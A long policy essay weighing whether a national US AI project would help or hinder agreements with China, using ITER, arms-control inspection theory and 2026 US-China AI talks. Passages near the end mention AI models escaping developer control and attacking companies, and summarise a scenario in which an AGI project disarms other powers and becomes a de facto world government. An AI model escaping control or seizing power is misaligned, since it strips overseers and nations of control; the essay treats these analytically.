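By 1968, Soviet and French laser fusion research looked more advanced than the American program. The US government raised spending tenfold and, by 1971, declassified parts of the work to speed it up. Being behind a rival can encourage openness, but in this case the release was only partial and the national program grew. Governments never merged their laser fusion programs as they did their magnetic fusion programs.

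### A Soviet design and a summit

In 1968, at a conference in Novosibirsk, Artsimovich reported that a Soviet machine called T-3 had heated plasma to 10 million degrees and held it for 20 milliseconds. T-3 was a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets and a current through the plasma keep the fuel away from the walls. The result was so good that many Western physicists doubted it. The Soviets invited a British team to bring its own measuring equipment to Moscow. The visit went ahead even though the Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia in the meantime, and in 1969 the team confirmed the result. Western laboratories then switched to tokamaks, and ITER is also a tokamak.

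Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed an agreement on peaceful atomic energy in 1973, and a protocol on joint fusion projects followed in 1974. Talks that began in 1977 led to INTOR, a joint reactor study that the Soviets proposed through the International Atomic Energy Agency. By the time Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, fusion was one of the few subjects on which their scientists already had a common plan. According to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, the two leaders agreed to develop fusion "for the benefit of all mankind".

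Cost was also a reason to collaborate. In 1987 the Energy Department and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment told lawmakers that working alone was too expensive and that the American program needed "an unprecedented degree of collaboration" with Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union, Porro reported in The Scientist. The Office of Technology Assessment (1987) also described how far away fusion power was. In 1986 the best American machine reached conditions that would have produced about 23 percent as much fusion power as the heating put into the plasma. Even at 100 percent, the whole experiment would have given back less than 3 percent of the electricity it used.

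The United States was ahead in some areas, such as firing frozen fuel pellets into the plasma. It built pellet injectors for foreign machines and got access to those machines in return, so sharing brought benefits before anyone had signed a treaty for a joint reactor.

The United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan began designing ITER together in April 1988, during the Cold War. They finished the first design in December 1990. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia took its place, and in 1992 the four partners signed a six-year agreement to do the detailed engineering, with teams in California, Germany and Japan.

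### Leaving, returning and choosing a site

Building the machine as designed would have cost about €10 billion. The United States pulled out over the price in 1998, agreeing to only one more year of design work. Its partners continued without it, and by 2001 they had shrunk the machine and halved the estimate to €5 billion.

The United States rejoined ITER in 2003, after a National Academy of Sciences panel endorsed the project. The panel had members from other fields make its main recommendations, to reduce the chance that fusion scientists would vote for fusion by default. China and South Korea joined the same year. China's membership was in one respect a bigger step than the original bargain with Moscow, because by then Russia was a weak former rival and China a growing one. But the United States had had a formal fusion agreement with China since 1986.

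The partners then disagreed for 18 months over where to build it. The European Union, Russia and China wanted Cadarache in France, while Japan, the United States and South Korea wanted Rokkasho in northern Japan. In 2005 Japan accepted Cadarache in return for a larger share of jobs and contracts than its contribution would have earned, as well as European help with fusion research in Japan. India joined shortly afterwards, and the seven members signed the ITER agreement in November 2006, 21 years after Reagan and Gorbachev met.

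The dispute over where to build ITER was about prestige and local jobs, since every member would get the results regardless. The site of a joint AI project would matter far more, because the host government could seize the computers and the model weights.

### Building a reactor from seven members' parts

Europe, as the host, covers 45.6 percent of the construction cost and the other six members cover about 9.1 percent each, according to ITER. The members provide nine-tenths of this as finished parts and buildings instead of money. Each has an agency with its own staff and budget, which hires companies at home to make the parts. In return, every member gets all the scientific results and intellectual property the project generates.

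ITER concedes in its *FAQs* that dividing up the most important components among its members made the project considerably more complex. The members did it anyway because each wanted its own factories and engineers to be ready for the next step, a demonstration power plant, so the shared project was partly preparation for national ones.

The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that holds the plasma, shows the disadvantage of dividing manufacturing among members. South Korea made four of its nine sectors and Europe made five, and workers in France have to weld them into one airtight ring. According to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*, repairing the edges where the sectors meet took three years, until 2026.

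The arrangement also makes members hard to expel. Russia remained in ITER after it invaded Ukraine, and in June 2026 the project's council, which includes Russia, China and the United States, resolved to keep working together, according to ITER (2026). Britain, which had welcomed Kurchatov and checked the Soviet tokamak, lost its place through Brexit, and in 2023 it chose to pursue a domestic fusion strategy instead of negotiating to rejoin.

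### The price of sharing

By 2010 ITER's estimated cost had risen from €5 billion to about €15 billion. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives a current figure of €22 billion, from the trade publication NucNet. No total is exact, because each member pays its own manufacturers and the same magnet can cost more in one country than in another.

ITER was supposed to produce its first plasma in 2016, but the date slipped to 2019, then 2020, then 2025. Under the plan announced in 2024, research will start in 2034 and the first experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039, at an extra cost of about €5 billion. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) argues that the real delay is about four years, since the machine that starts up in 2034 will be far more complete than the one planned for 2025, and the previous plan didn't call for tritium until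 2035. This is reasonable, but it measures the delay only against the previous plan, made in 2016, which was itself late.

Sharing did not cause all of this. The organization also blames Covid, faulty parts and optimistic planning, and large national projects run late too. In 2014 an independent review found the project in "a malaise" and recommended an overhaul of its management. The work has gone better since the latest schedule took effect. In late November 2026 engineers installed the seventh of the reactor core's nine sections, about six months early, and they expect to install the last two in the first half of 2027.

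Fusion researchers could tolerate delays like these because no one else was close to building a fusion power plant. If a joint AI project took 21 years to get from a summit to a treaty, companies would have surpassed its planned system many times over before anyone started building it.

### Fusion becomes a race again

Governments and investors now compete to build the power plants that should come after ITER. ITER counts at least 43 private fusion ventures in 12 countries, with more than $7 billion in private investment. In 2024 China launched a consortium to build an industrial prototype, and the United States and Japan agreed to work together on commercial fusion. Britain updated its fusion strategy in 2026, and in June the US Energy Department published a roadmap to speed up commercialization.

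None of the members has left ITER to do this, and its council has encouraged the organization to share what it learns with private companies. But the members haven't proposed pooling the demonstration plants, where most of the commercial value should be.

A country has more reason to share research when the commercial market is further away. Suppose it could build an experimental reactor alone for €15 billion or pay €2 billion for a share in a joint one. Going alone would cost €13 billion more, but suppose it would give the country exclusive technology worth €100 billion once it reached the market. If the market is fifty years away and the country discounts future money at 5 percent a year, that technology is worth about €9 billion today, less than the extra cost, so the country should share. If the market is only ten years away, the technology is worth about €61 billion today, and the country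 should go alone. The two choices are equal at about 42 years.

This calculation gives a country less reason to share frontier AI than fusion. Companies already sell frontier AI, armed forces already use it, and many officials think a lead of a few months could matter. Its enormous cost is a reason to share. If going alone cost €80 billion more than sharing, the country in the example would share even with the market ten years off. But private investors have so far been willing to fund frontier AI, so Washington hasn't had to look for foreign partners as the fusion program did in 1987.

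### Did sharing research build trust?

Supporters of early cooperation can reply that shared research has benefits beyond its scientific results. The Soviet government let the British team, scientists from a hostile alliance, bring their instruments into one of its leading nuclear institutes in Moscow and check its claims by measuring the plasma. OSTI's chronology also traces later collaboration to personal connections between laboratory directors. When Reagan and Gorbachev needed something to agree on in 1985, fusion scientists from the two countries had known each other for almost thirty years.

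It is much less clear how far that trust spread. The two governments went on building warheads throughout those years, and the limits they accepted had other causes. The British visit also worked partly because the Soviets wanted credit for a breakthrough and the British wanted to know whether to copy it. A government whose AI system might be the basis of a decisive weapon would have less reason to invite outsiders to examine it.

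AI has also had a period of open research, and it didn't prevent a rivalry. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and laboratories in both China and the United States built on it. The leading American companies became more secretive as their systems began to work, and they now reveal much less about how they train their best models. Fusion research, by contrast, went from secrecy to openness as scientists discovered how hard it was.

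The closest equivalent to 1950s fusion research may be research on controlling and checking AI systems, such as detecting a model that deceives its developers or confirming how much computing power a training run used. Researchers are still far from solving these problems, and a country gains little if its rival fails to solve them. Some of this work could also help a laboratory build stronger systems, so governments would have to decide which parts they could safely publish, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1956.

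## Does government control make an agreement easier to sign and inspect?

Governments owned the missiles, space stations and most of the fusion laboratories in the historical cases, so leaders who reached a deal could order their own agencies to carry it out. Trump has no clear power to order OpenAI or Google to stop training a model. Supporters of a national project think it would let the government hold its AI developers to whatever it signed. They can also argue that one project would be easier for foreign inspectors to check than half a dozen companies. But a project that made an agreement easier to sign could still make it harder to inspect.

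### Who can stop a training run

The United States could carry out an agreement more quickly with a national project than with licensed companies. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that nobody will train a model above a certain size for two years. The president can tell the director of a national project to stop. If several companies build frontier AI under license, Congress has to pass a law that lets a regulator suspend their licenses, and the companies can lobby for exceptions and sue.

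A national project would give the government direct control over the companies most likely to violate an agreement, but Congress would still need to pass a law covering everyone else. Without one, a company outside the project, or a foreign firm renting an American data center, could legally train a model the agreement forbids.

Private industries have accepted limits verified by inspection before. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers commercial plants, although Congress didn't pass the law applying it to American companies until 1998. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that the industry pressed for limits on the inspections to protect its trade secrets. West Germany accepted international inspectors in its civilian nuclear program under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1967 its officials worried that the Soviets would use the inspections for industrial espionage,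 but they also saw that Moscow would have less reason to attack once it could confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

Washington can also act quickly against a private lab when it has a law to use. In June 2026, one letter from the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide. That letter relied on export law, which doesn't cover a company's decision to train a model in the United States. Washington therefore lacks the law it would need to keep a promise about training, but Congress could pass one without nationalizing any lab.

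A licensing law would also be harder to undo than a president's order to a national project, because repealing it takes a majority in both houses of Congress. Congress's slowness makes licensing a poor tool in an emergency, but it would reassure Beijing once the law was in force.

Another advantage of a national project is that the government would clearly be responsible for any violation. If an American company broke the agreement, Washington could claim it hadn't known, and Beijing might not believe it. But a government that wanted to cheat could hide more in a classified project than in a company whose employees can quit and talk to reporters.

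### Inspections that reveal too much

Rival states could save money by agreeing to stop an arms race, and each could prove that it isn't cheating by letting the other inspect its forces. Distrust alone therefore doesn't explain why such agreements are so rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspection itself is often the obstacle. An agreement needs enough transparency that cheating would probably be detected, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. If no level of access satisfies both needs, the two sides keep arming.

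In their model, one state could secretly arm and the other watches it. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher notices it with probability τ. A deal leaves the two states better off by a total of *S*, which is the most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. Successful arming is worth *G* more to the cheater than getting caught. Ignoring the discount on future payoffs, the deal holds if

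[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward a cheater would lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is what the cheater can expect to gain.

As an invented example, suppose an attempt costs 1, succeeds 20 percent of the time and is worth 40 if it succeeds, and *S* is 15. Cheating is then worth 7. If the watcher relies on spies and satellites that catch 10 percent of failed attempts, the left side is 4.2, so the deal collapses. Inspectors who catch 60 percent raise it to 10.2, which is enough. But if what the inspectors learn would make an attack worth 8 more to the watcher, the watcher will break the deal unless the deal gives it that 8 as well. That leaves only 7 to reward compliance, so the left side falls to about 4.8 and the deal collapses again. With these numbers, inspections work only if the information adds less than about 4.7 to the value of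 an attack.

Coe and Vaynman see this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors. They most needed to see his palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons programs and protected him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials largely missed that he was trying to protect himself, and took his obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons.

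A government may also refuse inspections to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown France how little military strength Britain had to back its promise of protection. The United States might have had a similar worry about admitting Soviet inspectors in 1946, when it had only about seven atomic bombs.

The great powers limited their battleships by treaty in 1922 and 1930. They needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could count them. The treaties held until the mid-1930s.

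American and Soviet negotiators found another way around the problem in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles. Moscow refused, and American officials later decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into their most sensitive factories. In the second round of talks they narrowed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

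Coe and Vaynman chose these cases to illustrate a theory, so the cases can't show how often the trade-off, rather than greed or domestic politics, prevents agreement. The cases are still important, because Coe and Vaynman estimate that the three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

### When a weapon looks like a product

Vaynman and Volpe use two features of a technology to judge how severe this trade-off is. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need closer access, and that access reveals more about the rest of the military and economy if the technology is widely used.

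They tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships, aircraft, tanks: limits checked by spies, or by inspections restricted to certain places and times |
| **Military uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel plants, chemical weapons: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites from the 1970s: almost no limits |

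They call the bottom right a "dead zone". The one agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious problems with verification.

Agreements to limit satellites became harder to reach as satellites became more useful. In the late 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban weapons that destroy satellites, but the same spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or to sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle in the ban. The Americans replied that they would never use it to attack satellites, but they couldn't find a way to prove this without revealing too much.

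Soviet missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets, which offers another explanation for the 1972 limits. When Johnson proposed his freeze in 1964, the Soviets launched both from similar pads using the same boosters, so the Americans demanded inspections. By 1971 the missiles sat in silos and the space rockets had become much larger, and the Americans dropped the demand. Coe and Vaynman give more of the credit to better spy satellites. Moscow had also nearly caught up with the United States by then. Because all three changes came at about the same time, we can't tell from this case which mattered most.

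Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, and they call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". A military AI system may look just like a civilian one from outside because its purpose is hidden in the software. A government that let inspectors examine that software might reveal something about every other system built on it.

That forecast goes beyond their evidence. Their 24 technologies don't include AI, and they left out technologies that only improve other weapons, which describes much of military AI. They are also writing about AI in general, whereas an agreement that covered only the largest training runs would concern a small number of very large buildings.

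### Inspecting a commercial data center and a classified one

A commercial data center rents its chips to many customers. One may be training a chatbot and another designing drugs, but the chips look the same. To check whether anyone is training a forbidden model, an inspector has to find out what the chips are doing, which could expose customers' data, trade secrets and perhaps military work. By Vaynman and Volpe's standards, this is close to the worst case.

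But commercial operators already keep some of the records an inspector would want. They track how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, to bill them. A company could falsify those records, but a tamper-proof meter that reported only the totals could do for training runs what the sensor did for missiles. Both governments would have to trust the meter, and nobody has yet built one into leading chips.

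A classified data center used only for frontier training would be easier to interpret, because inspectors would know its purpose and could measure the size of each run. But they would also learn where the project kept its weights, how it protected them, and which cooling and power systems it depended on, all of which would be useful to a government planning sabotage. If the armed forces ran their own AI on the site, a visit might reveal military operations too. Washington would then have some of the problem Saddam Hussein had with weapons inspections, because inspectors would most need to enter the building that held what the government most wanted to protect.

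The effect of government control on inspection depends on what the agreement limits. Verifying a cap on the size of training runs might need only meters and a count of chips, which a classified site could perhaps accept. An agreement on models' capabilities or safety would require inspectors to test the models themselves. Companies already let outsiders test many of their systems, but a military project would have far more reason to refuse.

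A single project is also harder to check than it sounds, because inspectors have to confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model somewhere else. Suppose a country has 50 data centers large enough for a forbidden run, and inspectors can visit ten a year. If companies do frontier work in all 50, inspectors have a 20 percent chance of visiting the site of a secret run. Now suppose a national project moves all permitted frontier work to five sites, and inspectors visit each of those every year. That leaves five visits for the other 45 data centers, so the chance of visiting the site of a secret run there is only 11 percent. The declared sites are better covered, but a government that meant to cheat would use one of the others.

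Katzke and Futerman, however, would supplement inspections with satellites, controls on chips, whistleblowers and outside auditors, so that one method could catch what another missed. Whistleblowers and outside auditors are better suited to private labs than to government projects. Staff at private labs move between companies and sometimes complain in public, while an employee who exposed a classified project would risk prison.

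Separating frontier training from everything else would probably be the most useful step, because inspectors could then examine it without seeing military operations or customers' data. A civilian national project could do this, and so could a license that required companies to train their largest models at dedicated sites. A military project that trained and used models in the same place would make it harder to inspect training without exposing military operations.

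### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman accept that controls on AI in general are unlikely to work, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give, but they think superintelligence is an exception. A project to build it would need the largest data centers, which satellites could detect during construction without an inspector entering any building. Superintelligence would also stay separate from the rest of the economy "so long as it is not developed". If they are right, an agreement against superintelligence belongs near the top left of the table, with long-range missiles.

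Large data centers would be hard to hide. Satellites can show how big they are and how much power they use, but not what their chips are computing. Companies now build enormous data centers to train and run commercial models, so a large one isn't suspicious in itself.

Other features of the technology also count against the claim. Vaynman and Volpe judge how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses partly by whether the two develop along the same path and how quickly one can be converted into the other. A company trying to build a better assistant and a government trying to build superintelligence would use similar chips, staff and methods for most of the way. Unlike turning a cargo ship into a battleship, which takes a shipyard, converting a commercial cluster requires only running a different program, and outside observers would see no change.

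Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread a training run over many smaller sites, or if better methods greatly reduced the computing power required. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a data center one-eighth the size could train an equally capable model. An agreement that covered only the largest sites would exclude that data center unless the parties kept lowering the size limit.

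The claim also holds only until a government has superintelligence. That government would then want to use it in its army and economy, and inspection would no longer be easy, so states would have to agree before anyone built it.

The claim holds best for the kind of project its authors oppose, a huge government compound devoted to superintelligence. It holds less well for companies that reach superintelligence gradually while selling their models to the public. So a national project might well be easier to recognize than private development, which counts in its favor. But inspectors enforcing a ban would be looking for a project disguised as ordinary business.

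Katzke and Futerman can reply that verification doesn't have to be perfect when both sides fear a race. They also expect that governments could reveal information about training fairly safely if they kept their training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI. This separation is sensible, but governments would have to make it before inspections began.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed while the labs stayed private

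American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI repeatedly, although the United States has had no national AI project. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check that either country was complying.

Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there that the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety, and that they could have this conversation because the United States was "in the lead". Private companies had built the lead that he said made the talks possible.

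At the Washington summit in September, the two governments agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also established what the White House calls the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The American fact sheet doesn't define an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it isn't clear what each government would have to tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US government would presumably tell China if an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked a Chinese bank, but nothing published obliges it to do so if the model attacked only American companies, as AI agents did that summer.

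Bessent described a larger agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about how much the two countries differ.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that the agreement did not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks. In Xinhua's account, which Rediff (2026) quotes, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains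 under human control". This is consistent with Bessent's version, but it is one leader's proposal and doesn't mention weapons.

The leaders could have put their agreement on AI in writing, since on the same day Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026).

Even Bessent's version is loose, because he described it in two ways in one interview. Requiring human involvement in "any military decisions" would cover an air-defense system that fires on its own at an incoming missile, while a rule about major operations would not. A human could also be involved only by pressing a button when the machine recommends it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on the machine's recommendations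 unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay with people. He added that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies.

The United States has similar ambitions. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and AI. Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgment in the armed forces haven't passed, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

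Vaynman and Volpe suggested in 2023 that governments could regulate how states use AI, since limits on the technology itself would be so hard to check. The Shenzhen understanding takes that approach. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledged that a government can respond to a violation of such rules only after the damage is done. Under the Shenzhen understanding, it might not recognize the violation even then, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

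### What both governments refuse

Trump told reporters during the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. He estimated that the United States led China by a year or more and said he would rather not "integrate", because a leading country doesn't open up its technology. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

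After Shenzhen, Trump sounded more flexible. According to Frudd, he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some joint guardrails, but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with the AI race, in which the United States had to stay ahead. He also promised to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and to computing power abroad.

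China hasn't offered to slow down either, and its regulators don't plan to pause its labs. Neither government has publicly offered to cap the size of training runs, delay a model, or let the other inspect a lab.

### Did private ownership keep the agreements thin?

Someone who sees no need for a national project can point out that private ownership didn't stop Trump and Xi from talking about AI at three summits in one year. They agreed on a hotline and a dialogue, and apparently on a principle for military AI. A classified American project might have made Beijing less willing to do even this.

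Supporters of a national project can answer that each leader made promises only about things his government already controlled, such as its nuclear weapons, armies and telephone lines. The record does not commit OpenAI or DeepSeek to anything. If leaders can trade only what they control, a government that controlled its labs would have more to offer.

But the record shows little sign that a lack of government control prevented an agreement. Washington suspended Anthropic's models in June and persuaded OpenAI to restrict another, so it could have offered Beijing some commitment about releases. Trump said he didn't want to slow down, because the United States was winning. He didn't say that he wanted to but couldn't make the companies obey. He would have had the same reason with a national project, and a stronger one if it had lengthened the lead. Bessent credited the lead with making the talks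 possible in May, and four months later Trump gave it as his reason for not sharing.

China's leaders face neither an independent legislature nor courts that would readily block an order to a private company, so they have more power over their labs than Trump has over American ones. They haven't used that power to offer a cap or an inspection.

The early nuclear agreements were limited too, even though governments owned every warhead. The hotline and the partial test ban came in 1963, fourteen years after the first Soviet test, and the first limits on the superpowers' arsenals came nine years after that. Washington and Beijing agreed to open a channel for AI incidents only in September 2026, so it would be surprising if they had already agreed to caps and inspections under any form of ownership.

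A change of leader may matter more than nationalization. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a transition to a new leader, can make arms control between rivals possible. A president who feared AI more than Trump does could offer more, but would still need Congress to pass a law before he could promise a limit on private training.

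The exchange on testing that Bessent described is the first item on the agenda that depends much on the companies. American officials can already describe their testing methods to Chinese counterparts. To promise that every frontier model would pass a test before release, they would have to make their voluntary arrangement with the labs compulsory, as some people in Washington wanted in June. That would require a law or an enforceable contract with each company, but not a national project.

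## Would there be time to share power after taking the lead?

In 2026, the United States and China took four months to go from promising an AI protocol to agreeing on an incident channel that commits them to very little. A government that planned to take the lead in AI and share power later would need a far more demanding agreement. It would have to finish the talks while it was ahead, but before it was so far ahead that it no longer needed anyone's consent.

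### How long past agreements took

The American atomic monopoly lasted 49 months, from July 1945 to August 1949. Four of these seven agreements took longer than that:

| Agreement | Counting from | Until | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | June 1963 | 8 |
| US–British Mutual Defence Agreement | Sputnik, October 1957 | July 1958 | 9 |
| First strategic arms limits | Start of talks, November 1969 | May 1972 | 30 |
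| International Space Station | Gore and Chernomyrdin's announcement, September 1993 | January 1998 | 53 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Start of talks, October 1958 | August 1963 | 57 |
| ITER | Geneva summit, November 1985 | November 2006 | 252 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | First atomic test, July 1945 | July 1968 | 276 |

These figures depend heavily on where the count starts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed 23 years after the first bomb, but only about ten months after Washington and Moscow had agreed on identical drafts. Within two months of Russia freezing its rocket deal with India, Gore and Chernomyrdin agreed to build a space station together, and engineers were building modules while lawyers were still working out the legal terms.

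Leaders can commit quickly and settle the details later. That would be harder with AI. A rival would have little reason to trust a vague promise from a country that was getting stronger every month, so before giving up its own frontier program, it would want to know who would hold the weights and who could inspect them.

A government may also use only a small part of its lead for talks. Baruch presented his plan 11 months after the first atomic test, and by about then the Truman administration had given up on an agreement. The United States kept its atomic monopoly for another three years.

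### How far ahead is the United States?

The research institute Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In September, Trump estimated the lead at a year or more.

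Epoch counts from a model's public release. American labs often use their best models internally for months before that, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. Several Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough chips can run them. America's lead over many other countries is therefore not much longer than its lead over China.

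Part of the dispute is over what China could do without American labs to follow. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese labs stay close behind by training on the outputs of American models (distillation), buying data a few months late at a much lower price, and copying methods that American labs have already shown to work. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that America's advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that gap.

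If a national project kept its best models to itself, Chinese labs would have less to copy, and the lead might grow toward 13 months. But the project would also withhold those models from allies, and Beijing would find it harder to tell how far behind China was.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026), Parrack calls a lead in models "functionally illusory" if China can steal or copy it overnight. He puts more weight on computing power, estimating that the United States has about nine times as much as China and should keep that advantage for years. A leading American lab has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. On that estimate, the United States could let China catch up and then retake the lead. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power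 while the United States couldn't. A national project would be one way for the United States to pool its own.

Each month of lead may also mean a larger gap in capability than it used to. In the autumn, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Chinese labs don't speed up as much, the same seven-month lead would leave them further behind.

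### What safety work leaves for talks

Suppose the United States has a 12-month lead over China, pauses capability development for six months to make its models safe, and doesn't resume it while negotiating. If China continues at full speed, six months are left for talks. If Chinese progress falls to half speed because there is nothing new to copy, the lead lasts 24 months, which leaves 18 for talks.

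| Lead at the start | Time for talks if China keeps its full speed | Time for talks if China slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 6 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 24 months | 18 months | 42 months |

Six months would be enough for something like the 2026 incident channel. In 18 months, governments could have negotiated the hotline or the Mutual Defence Agreement, though that agreement was between allies. They could also have finished the test ban, counting from the Cuban crisis and leaving out the four years of talks before it. Only the longest case, 42 months, would be enough for the first limits on strategic arms. None of these periods would have been long enough for the space station, the one agreement here that merged two rivals' programs.

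The half-speed figure is a guess. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American labs' computing power or their use of AI in research would erase much of the lead, though probably not all. Withholding finished models from the public might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese labs would have to wait for them too.

Six months is also longer than Anthropic's recent safety delays. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that the company held back its Mythos model for four months. Amodei thinks this probably used up much of its lead, which was only several months long.

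Some researchers think the safety work would take far longer than six months. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead is much shorter than that. If he is right, a country that waited until its AI was safe before negotiating would run out of time, and it would need an agreement to do the safety work at all.

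The United States could keep improving its models during the talks. That would preserve its lead, but it would also mean building the systems that the agreement was supposed to govern.

### Could the talks go faster?

An advocate of taking the lead first can reply that past negotiators didn't have advanced AI to help them. AI systems could draft treaty text and work through thousands of possible compromises. An AI inspector might also examine a rival's training records, report only whether the rival had complied, and then be deleted, so that the inspecting side learned no secrets.

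Drafting seldom held up the earlier agreements, though. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wrote a plan for controlling atomic energy in about two months, but governments then failed to agree on it. The ITER partners spent 18 months arguing about where to put the reactor. An AI inspector would help with a real obstacle, but both governments would have to trust it. China might reasonably distrust one built by the United States, which would have the better AI, and the United States would worry about what data a Chinese one was sending home.

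Shared alarm has a better record of producing quick agreement. The hotline and the test ban soon followed the Cuban missile crisis. In 1991, Bush and Gorbachev announced nuclear cuts about a week apart, shortly after a failed coup in Moscow raised fears about who controlled Soviet warheads. But none of these steps required inspectors, and negotiations on the test ban had begun four years before the crisis.

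A frightening AI incident might likewise help governments finish an agreement they had already prepared. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came two months before Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel. But Bessent had promised an AI protocol two months before the attack, so the attack can't fully explain the agreement.

### A lead too large to share

A longer lead would allow more time for safety work and talks, but it could also remove the leader's reason to hold them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. The project might automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build an army and disarm other powers without bloodshed. It could then hand power back, but only if it chose to. The argument has several conditions:

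- The project can align its AI, so that its governing board has the final say over what the AI does.
- An intelligence explosion follows that is fast, continues for long enough to produce superintelligence, and doesn't depend on suppliers outside the project.
- Nobody stops the project in time. Other countries might do so by threatening war or withholding parts for making chips until they got access to the weights.

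Forethought calls the scenario speculative and the note unfinished work, but says nobody can rule out the kind of intelligence explosion it requires.

On this argument, a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can monitor and seize it. Only other countries could restrain a national project. Forethought still prefers a government-led project to a private one, because democracies have experience governing political power and companies don't. But it thinks several democratic governments should run the project together, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It also wants the arrangement to expire after a fixed time, partly because AGI could help design a better one.

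That would not give China a share of control. Outsiders would get much the same benefits and promises as in MacAskill's treaty, and Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. It also thinks the prospect of a world government would make excluded countries more likely to steal model weights, cut corners on safety or attack.

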